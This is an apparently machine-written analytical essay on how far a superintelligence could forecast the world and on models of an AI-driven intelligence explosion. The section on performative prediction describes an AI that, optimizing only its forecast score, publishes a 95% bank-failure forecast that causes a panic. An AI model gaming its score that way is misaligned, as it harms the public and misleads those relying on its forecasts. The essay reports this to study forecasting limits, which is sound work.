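A superintelligent Moriarty would average no more than 40 if Holmes rolled suitable dice and kept the result secret. He might do much better if Holmes tried to choose randomly in his head, because people tend to fall into patterns. A weaker player can therefore protect himself with a good source of randomness, at least in a game like this one, where he knows the options and what they are worth.

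### Forecasts that come true after publication

Holmes and Moriarty want opposite things. Most people who hear a forecast don't want to defeat the forecaster, but they may still change their plans. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast can still be correct after people react to it.

Suppose that 80% of drivers will use a bridge tomorrow if nobody publishes a forecast. If a traffic service forecasts that a share F will use it, some drivers will go another way to avoid the queue, and the actual share will be

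A = 0.8 − 0.6F

A forecast of 80% would reduce the share to 32%, so it would be badly wrong. But a forecast of 50% would lead to a share of 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which matches the forecast. This is a fixed point, a forecast that remains true after people respond to it.

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that there is always at least one fixed point if the outcome has upper and lower limits, as a share does, and if people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. When F is 0, A can't be lower than F, and when F is 1, A can't be higher. So if A changes without jumps as F rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some value of F. To find that value, the forecaster also has to know what would happen without a public forecast and how people would react to each possible one. A superintelligence might be much better than people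 at working this out.

Superintelligence would not help if the reaction to a public forecast were discontinuous. Suppose a general will attack if the published chance of an attack is below 50%, and will stay at home otherwise. Whatever chance the AI publishes, its Brier score will be at least 0.25, which is the score for always saying 50%. This is true even if the AI knows the general's rule perfectly. Once it had decided what to publish, however, it could privately predict his choice without error.

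The general's case also shows a gap in an argument that human behaviour is predictable. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani defends such predictions against the science communicator Brett Hall, and says that Popper ruled out only predictions about the course of history. Masrani argues that if every prediction about people had to be wrong, he could make any of them right by reversing it. This works for his example of a landlord who gets upset about unpaid rent, but not for the general, who would hear the reversed prediction and reverse his decision too.

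Masrani also compares reactions to forecasts with measurement in physics. Checking a tyre's pressure lets out a little air, and physicists use statistics to deal with such disturbances. The comparison seems right for small, haphazard reactions, but averaging many observations can't remove a reaction that always moves the outcome away from the forecast. The forecaster has to include that reaction in the model, as the traffic service does.

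### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers now study this problem as "performative prediction", after a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. A prediction is performative if using it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

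In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model that makes the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows from using it, and ℓ for the size of an error, the quantity to minimise is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with each outcome Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces, so there is no reason to retrain it. It is performatively optimal if it minimizes PR(θ). The two can be different models.

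Repeated retraining can lead to a stable model if people don't react too strongly to its predictions. Suppose the traffic service always announces the share of drivers who used the bridge the day before. If it starts by announcing 80%, the share would be 32% that day, then about 61%, 44% and 54%, before gradually settling at 50%. If drivers reacted twice as strongly to any departure from 50%, each forecast would miss by more than the last, until almost everyone used the bridge one day and almost nobody the next. A forecast of 50% would come true in both cases, but in the second case the service would never reach it by repeating the previous day's share.

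More than one forecast can also be accurate once published. Suppose publishing a 10% chance that a bank will fail keeps its customers calm, and the true chance is then 10%. Publishing a 95% chance instead causes a panic that raises the true chance to 95%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. An AI optimizing only for its score would therefore do better by publishing the second forecast and causing the panic.

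Brier's rule rewards honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the probability of the event, but here it does. A superintelligence with a large audience would often be choosing between outcomes as well as predicting them, and its accuracy would not show whether it had chosen well.

### Superintelligences forecasting one another

If there were several superintelligences, each would have to predict what the others predicted it would do. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game of pure conflict, like the one between Holmes and Moriarty, each player's average result is the same in every equilibrium. An outsider could therefore predict how well two perfect players would do on average, but not what either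 would do in a particular game.

Most games are not pure conflict, and many have several equilibria. Suppose two AIs must each choose one of two communication standards, and both get 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium both choose the first standard, and in another both choose the second. In a third, both choose at random and match half the time. Assuming that the players are more intelligent doesn't rule out any of these equilibria. The result may depend on an earlier habit, or on which AI happened to announce its choice first.

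Repeated games allow even more outcomes. According to a family of results called folk theorems, if players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of outcomes can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others worked against it. Two AIs that deal with each other every day might cooperate for decades, or one might regularly give way to the other. To predict which, a forecaster would need to know their history, their goals, and whether each expected the other to keep to the pattern.

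AIs might also be able to read one another's code, which people can't do with each other's brains. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could let programs cooperate even if they meet only once. For example, each program could cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own, and refuse otherwise. But he also proved a kind of folk theorem for such programs, so many different outcomes are again possible.

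Superintelligences could make themselves easier to predict if they wanted to. Two AIs that run competing shipping fleets might agree on a timetable and let inspectors check that they follow it. An outsider could then use the timetable to forecast where a ship will be next month, as long as both AIs think the agreement is worth keeping.

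## Events missing from the model, and the shortage of past cases

Even if both AIs kept to a timetable, it would mislead an outsider who had never considered that a ship could get stuck across a canal. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal, blocked it for six days and held up hundreds of other ships. Someone who gave such a blockage a tiny probability and someone who never considered it would both have been surprised, but the first misjudged the probability of an event that the second had left out entirely.

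Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all, which is different from giving it a low probability. If a forecaster gives a possibility a 1% chance and then sees evidence that is 99 times as likely if it is true as if it is false, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 50%. A forecaster who has never thought of the possibility has no probability to update, and will probably explain the evidence some other way.

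Unawareness also differs from what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases, as fire insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to measure in these ways, such as a manufacturer's decision to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer knows that sales might disappoint but has no records of identical factories from which to work out the chance. People can still make useful estimates in such cases, as superforecasters did for one-off political events, but they can't estimate the chance of something that has not occurred to them.

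One overlooked outcome can change every number in a forecast. Imagine someone in 1995 forecasting how most people will listen to recorded music in 2015:

| Outcome | First forecast | Same ratios kept | Ratios changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| MiniDiscs | 30% | 24% | 19% |
| Cassettes | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Over the internet | not considered | 20% | 20% |

A friend mentions the internet, and the forecaster gives it a 20% chance. The chances of all the other outcomes must fall, although nobody has learned anything about CDs. One proposed rule, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the chances of the old outcomes in the same ratio, as in the third column. But the new outcome may also change the relative chances of the old ones. If people will be playing music on computers, a disc that computers can read seems more likely to succeed than one they can't, so the last column might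 be more sensible.

### Leaving room for surprises

A careful forecaster can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. With enough past cases, the forecaster can estimate how much to reserve. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a factory has recorded 200 stoppages, and ten causes have occurred only once each, the chance that the next stoppage will have a completely new cause is about 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. The factory manager still won't know what that cause will be or how much damage it will do.

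Good's method needs a long record of similar events, and there is no such record for an intelligence explosion. Laplace's rule of succession is a common substitute. If something has had n chances to happen and never has, the rule gives this probability that it will happen at least once in the next m:

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Yudkowsky (2013) uses this kind of reasoning in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. New AI designs had repeatedly surpassed earlier ones in intelligence or in how much they searched, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the next such design had much less than a 50% chance of setting one off, but that the chance of some design doing so over several decades was much higher.

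The answer depends on what counts as a chance. AI research was about 60 years old when he wrote. If each year counts as a chance, the rule gives 5 ÷ 66, or about 8%, for an explosion within the next five years. If each design counts as a chance, and developers try as many designs in those five years as in the previous sixty, it gives about 50%. A forecaster with thousands of past cases could check which way of counting worked better, but there are none, so the choice is a matter of judgement. A superintelligence would have no past explosions to count either.

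### Decisions that depend on the unknown

A probability for the catch-all is not enough to make a decision, because the decision also depends on how good or bad the surprises would be. The philosopher Joe Roussos raised this as a problem for longtermists in 2021. Suppose a policy will produce 10 units of benefit if the future turns out in one of the ways people have imagined, and that there is a 10% chance of something else, with value v. The expected benefit is

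0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × v = 9 + 0.1v

The policy is worthwhile unless v is below −90. But if we know only that v is between −200 and 200, the expected benefit could be anywhere from −11 to 29, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to go ahead. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, may be a real example. Its intended effect is easy to describe, but over centuries its value might depend mostly on political and ecological side effects that nobody has imagined.

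In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) applies this to anyone who wants to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and for all time. He argues that to prefer one action to another on those grounds, people need reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves would judge its total consequences better. He adds that their own picture of the consequences is too rough to tell what that ideal version would conclude, so they have no reason on those grounds to prefer any action to any other.

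DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unknown benefits outweigh unknown harms is different from knowing that they cancel out. Discovering a new side effect should change what people expect of the ones still undiscovered, and there is no reason for the total to stay at exactly zero. People may also notice some kinds of possibility more readily than others, such as the ones that interest them.

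Greaves and MacAskill (2021) had already considered a version of this problem in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to benefit the far future. These people would probably have missed the value of science and might have backed spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill accept that we may be in a similar position, but don't think this calls for a new decision theory. They see failing to think of something as much like lacking any other information. A decision can be reasonable given what someone knew and still turn out badly, and a catch-all possibility can stand for whatever they didn't think of.

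They also point out that comparing the known options is not irrational just because there are better ones nobody has thought of. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the best action is also the best for the far future in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose, partly because people are unaware of the relevant options. A superintelligence could help a great deal here, since it might think of and describe options that people had missed.

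*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares DiGiovanni's worry with radical scepticism, such as doubt that the external world exists. Anyone who gave up every belief they could not prove to a determined sceptic would have almost none left. During the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026, writers entered 76 essays in a competition for the best criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. None changed the judges' minds significantly, though DiGiovanni was one of the three.

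I think Greaves and MacAskill are right that unawareness does not require a new kind of decision theory, but their catch-all still needs a value, and they don't explain where it would come from. How much this matters depends on the question. DiGiovanni's argument is about total consequences across the universe, and he accepts that people can compare options in much simpler problems. A forecast of the sea level in 2076 can go wrong in fewer ways than a judgment about whether a policy will have been good for the world by then, which is the kind of question people would most like to leave to a superintelligence.

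DiGiovanni's ideal reasoner has the same evidence as we do but reasons far better, so a superintelligence would come closer to that standard than any person. But the superintelligence could still be unaware of some possibilities, unless there is a way of forecasting that leaves nothing out.

### A predictor that leaves nothing out

A forecaster's list of hypotheses may contain nothing like the truth. Yudkowsky notes that many important theorems about Bayesian reasoning don't apply in that case. In theory, the most thorough remedy is Solomonoff induction, because it considers every computable hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff published the method, also called universal induction, in 1964.

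Each hypothesis is a computer program that makes predictions. It starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the starting weight. As observations come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well. The forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

It is easy to show why this method learns so quickly. Suppose the true rule is a program of length L, and that it gives the whole record of observations a probability P. The universal predictor's own probability for that record, M, includes the true rule's share, so

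M ≥ 2^(−L) × P

Statisticians measure surprise in bits, as log₂(1 ÷ probability). The predictor's total surprise is therefore at most L bits more than that of someone who knew the true rule from the start, however long the record gets. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down and the predictor forecasts daily for a century, the extra surprise averages less than 0.03 bits per forecast.

However, this limits only the total surprise, and most of it could still come at once. For example, the rule "things go on as before until 2040, then change completely" might take 20 more bits to write down than "things go on as before". It would then start with about a millionth of the simpler rule's weight. Both rules fit everything before 2040 equally well, so nothing observed before then can raise the longer rule's weight relative to the simpler one's. The predictor has considered the change, but may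 still give it odds of a million to one. It would recover soon after 2040, and its average score for the century would be excellent, but it would have failed to forecast the change, which is what people needed from it.

The weights also depend on the programming language, because a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. This can matter a lot when there are few observations, but it hardly matters with a long enough record, since translating between languages adds only a fixed length. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language could have practical effects, and suggest collecting as much relevant data as possible.

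Computers can only approximate universal induction, because some programs run forever without producing a prediction and there is no general way to tell which. The simplest approximations improve steadily only if computing power grows very rapidly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can also be seen as a rough approximation. That could give an AI a much wider range of hypotheses than any person has, though not a complete one.

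Every predictor that a computer can run will fail in some cases, because someone can write a program that runs the predictor, checks which outcome it assigns the higher probability, and produces the opposite. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against the idea of a perfect mechanical rule for learning from experience.

Solomonoff's predictor avoids this trap only because no computer can run it, and that creates another gap. Its list of possible worlds was meant to be complete but includes only computable ones, and a world that contained the predictor itself would not be computable. AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions, has the same problem. It can't represent itself as part of the world or represent a world that contains another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows for worlds containing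 other such agents, but the extension describes ideal agents and doesn't show how to build one.

### Whether surprises favour the more intelligent

Yudkowsky argues that unknown possibilities should, on balance, make a more intelligent agent more powerful than we expect. People in the nineteenth century did not foresee molecular nanotechnology, and people today can do things that would have looked like magic in the eleventh century. The true laws of physics may allow both very good and very bad investments that nobody has thought of. An intelligent agent will look for the good ones and avoid the bad ones, so it gains from variety even if both kinds are equally common.

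The value of being able to refuse a technology depends on how accurately an agent can predict its effects. Suppose an unfamiliar technology is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 100. An agent that has to adopt it gains nothing on average. An agent that can refuse it, and always knows in advance which outcome it will bring, averages 0.5 × 100 = 50. If the agent's judgement is right only 80% of the time, it averages 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 30. If its judgement is right half the time, it averages zero.

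So the advantage depends on recognising bad surprises beforehand and being free to refuse them. Greater intelligence should help an agent recognise them, but nobody can refuse an earthquake or a weapon that a rival has invented. An agent may also benefit from a discovery while the people who asked it for advice bear the losses.

Yudkowsky cautions that new physics can take possibilities away, as the discovery of the speed-of-light limit did. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. He is also uneasy that appeals to unknown possibilities seem impossible to defeat, because they would be just as persuasive in a world where no useful surprises remained. He doesn't know how people in such a world could find this out.

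His argument is persuasive about how powerful a superintelligence could be, but it has little to do with how well one could forecast. It supports Vinge's view that people could not foresee what a superintelligence would do. The superintelligence's own forecasts would still have to deal with surprises it could not prevent.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Information can also be missing from a model because nobody collected it. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published an unusually thorough test of how much this matters, in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth, many of them born to unmarried parents. The data covered 4,242 families and contained nearly 13,000 variables from five rounds of interviews and tests, the last when the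 children were nine.

The organisers asked researchers to predict six things about the families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. They gave teams the answers for half the families and judged the predictions on other families whose answers they had kept back. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many using complex machine-learning methods.

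The best predictions accounted for only about 20% of the variation in grades and in hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Accounting for 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by about 11% compared with predicting the average for everyone, because √0.8 is about 0.89. The best complex models were only slightly better than a simple statistical model that the organisers built with four variables: the mother's education, marital status, and race or ethnicity when the child was born, and a measure of the same or a similar outcome at age nine.

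The teams also tended to go wrong on the same families, whatever method they used, which suggests that they lacked information more than skill. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) used long interviews with 40 of the families to investigate this in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. The paper divides the error into a part that remains even in the best possible forecast from the data, and a part that comes from failing to find that forecast. The table lists the main sources of error, with invented examples.

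| Source of error | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the last interview | A parent falls ill when the child is 12 | More recent data |
| Something the study never asked about | A grandmother helps with homework every evening | More questions, or other records |
| An inaccurate measurement | A parent understates the family's debts | Bank records |
| Too few families to learn from | A rare combination of circumstances | More families, or better background knowledge |

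A superintelligence working from the same data could mainly reduce the last kind of error. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a family allow about a million combinations, and 4,242 families can cover very few of them. An AI that already knew a great deal about how families live would need fewer examples, and might beat all 160 teams. But it still couldn't detect a grandmother's help if the data contained no trace of it.

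The Challenge was a hard test in some ways, because the sample was small by the standards of machine learning, the outcomes came six years after the data, and today's AI models did not exist. Its results show that those methods could predict little from those data, but they do not establish a permanent limit on predicting people's lives.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy uses is local and soon out of date. A shipper, for example, might make a living from knowing which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing which houses are briefly available. Hayek thought central planners could never gather all this in time, because statistics work by leaving out such details.

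Markets use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users worldwide then economise on tin, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. A price is therefore a useful summary for a forecaster, who can nevertheless learn little from it about what caused it or how long that cause will last.

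Cheap AI could record much more of the local knowledge Hayek described. Cameras and sensors could measure the empty space on every ship, and software could transcribe meetings that would otherwise go unrecorded. If AI agents did the buying and selling, they would leave detailed logs. A superintelligence with access to all this could know far more about the present than any planning office could in 1945.

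Some of the knowledge would still be missing. The shipper makes money only while competitors don't know about the empty space, so he has a reason to keep the sensors out, and privacy laws may keep them away from families. Much skill also consists of things people can do but can't explain, though recordings of them at work might capture part of it. Some facts don't exist until somebody acts. For example, a customer may not know what she would pay for a house until she sees it and hears another offer.

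Recording more data adds detail about each case faster than it adds cases. If a government recorded everything that happened in its country for a year, it would have an enormous amount of data, but only about one country in one year. To learn how a childhood in the 2020s affects old age, it would still have to wait for the children to grow old.

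## The feedback loop and diminishing returns

A superintelligence can't forecast anything until somebody builds one, and the main reason to expect one soon is the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out I. J. Good's idea as an argument with three premises:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
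3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops people or AI systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might not want to build such an AI, governments might ban it, or an advanced AI might realise that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. He allowed centuries for the first premise to come true and decades for each of the others.

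For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise requires a method that people can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce a genius. Copying a brain into software has a similar problem, because a more exact copy would be no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is more promising, since a better algorithm or more training can produce a more intelligent system.

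The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. But the gains might halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

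Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within AI itself, rather than from outside it. He still thought the thesis plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, which an average person would not have done.

Two years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated how fast the process would be. Yudkowsky thought one project might improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected a more gradual rise, driven by many small innovations that spread between organisations. Neither had much data on how hard it is to improve AI, and later researchers have tried to collect some.

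### When progress speeds itself up

The usual model of the feedback loop adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that the same effort produces by about 29%.

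While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, so the threshold is r = 1.

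The table uses λ = 0.6 throughout and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Length of a doubling after ten doublings | 3 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| Time for the first 20 doublings | 5.6 years | 10 years | 32 years |

Whether r is just below or just above 1 makes a very large difference over twenty doublings, which is about a millionfold improvement, but hardly any over the first one or two. Even at r = 1.2, the acceleration is fairly gentle at first.

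### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. If software has improved at a steady rate, rising research effort must have exactly made up for ideas getting harder to find. So if software doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared the two rates in several areas of computing and found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1.

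Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made more formal estimates of r in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used academic publications to measure research effort and earlier estimates of how quickly software became more efficient. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues also give the 90% intervals, which are very wide. The interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The other two were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both included values above and below 1.

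From these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate how soon progress would be ten times faster than today if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They average the estimates for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times faster than today.

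The calculation depends heavily on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers ever duplicate each other's work. The table shows the results for a lower λ and the same starting point.

| λ | β | r | Software improvement before progress is ten times faster | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | about 370-fold | 1.4 years |
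| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | about a millionfold | 3 years |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | ten-billionfold | 5 years |

In the last row, software might reach its physical limits before progress became ten times faster, so an estimate of r above 1 doesn't by itself show that an explosion would be sudden. But in all three rows, progress starts at today's pace, and replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers would probably speed it up immediately.

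The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. Publications leave out much of the work done inside AI companies, and ideas cross between fields, as when language models adopted a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Most also treat a cleverer AI as equivalent to more researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius, in which case the true r would be higher still.

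The most worrying error would make the estimates too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the period they cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few inventions that work best at large scale might account for much of the measured gain. It also notes that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. Ho and Whitfill found that one plausible correction for fixed computing power would divide their estimates by three, leaving all of them below 1.

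### Ideas that get harder to find

Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research in many fields takes more and more effort to sustain the same rate of progress. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

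*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses this example, along with others from medicine and farming, to argue against an intelligence explosion. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A better angler would still have only the harder fish left to catch, so AI researchers would face the same problem as human ones.

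But the growth model already includes this effect, as β, and the chip figures imply a high value of r. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so r was about 5. It would probably be lower for AI research, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as people, and a software explosion would have to happen without additional computers. Still, ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the feedback loop, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

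Thorstad makes a better objection, which is that rapid growth might not last. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 fitted the trend well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Even if r is above 1 today, it could also fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

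This is a serious problem for Chalmers's argument about Turing. As Thorstad says, the argument relies on one moment at the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. It also equates intelligence with design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. The newer case for an explosion is less vulnerable to this criticism because it relies on measured growth rates in modern AI, but those measurements cover only a few years.

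Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing have brought only modest increases in intelligence. Computing power applied to chess and Go has grown exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen linearly. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, with every extra 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so those odds have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so this is a weak argument against an explosion. For the same reason, it is hard to say what "twice as intelligent" would mean in an argument for one.

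Thorstad's other reasons for doubt are physical limits and bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made almost instantaneous but the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. He is arguing against the claim that AI will quickly become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. That seems right, but an explosion that squeezed three years of progress into one would need much less sustained growth. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only a little beyond what we know now.

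### Twenty million researchers at once

The number of AI systems doing research could rise very suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. If AI matched a human expert at today's running costs, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true number might be ten times lower or higher.

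The standard growth model gives absurd results for a jump of that size. Suppose a company replaces 2,000 human researchers with 20 million AI systems that are just as good. With λ = 0.6, a 10,000-fold increase in researchers makes progress about 250 times faster (10,000^0.6). If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months before, it would now double every 13 hours, much less time than it takes to train a leading model.

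Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that the model leaves out the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. The model includes some duplication of effort, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, try them and then build on the results. Some AI experiments also have to wait for the results of others.

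Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves as quickly as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, so an r above 1 would not be enough for an explosion.

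AIs that do research have some advantages over people that might raise the limit. They can copy each other's knowledge instantly, share the results of every experiment, and start work without years of education. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-off gain when AIs take over research from people. Each AI could also become a better researcher, which wouldn't require more AIs working in parallel.

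But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones.

He still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. He mainly concludes that hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can be done in parallel. Researchers could measure this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and seeing at what group size extra agents stop helping.

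### How quickly the loop can turn

In the standard model, if r is above 1, the level of software becomes infinite by a fixed date. Ray Solomonoff, who devised universal induction, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, so computing speed would become infinite by then. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote.

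The shape of the growth curve affects how sudden an intelligence explosion would be, although nobody expects anything to become infinite. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this shape depends mainly on the feedback loop's generation time. The standard model treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next, but real developers have to finish an improvement before they can use it.

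Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per period. If growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after one period. If growth instead happens in one-period steps, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but it stays finite after any number of steps.

If A grows in steps, it can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many steps fit before that date. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. Generation times of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, never add up to more than 24 months. Times of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by the number of the step) also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. The size of each gain matters much less, because if the steps shorten fast enough, A becomes infinite even when each one adds the same small amount.

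It seems very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. Suppose each generation of software is twice as efficient as the last. The first takes three months, and each later one takes 10% less time, but none can take less than a week. Software would become infinitely efficient after 30 months without that minimum, but with it, the generations stop getting shorter after about 28 months and efficiency then doubles once a week.

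Ord thinks that in an explosion, progress could plausibly speed up while AI took over research and made each cycle shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as software approached its limits. In the invented example, doubling every week would take about another four months to use up the ten-trillion-fold improvement that Davidson and colleagues think possible.

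A minimum generation time rules out the most extreme explosions, but it would not make the others slow. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient training could shorten each new model's training time, as long as developers use some of the gains for speed instead of larger models.

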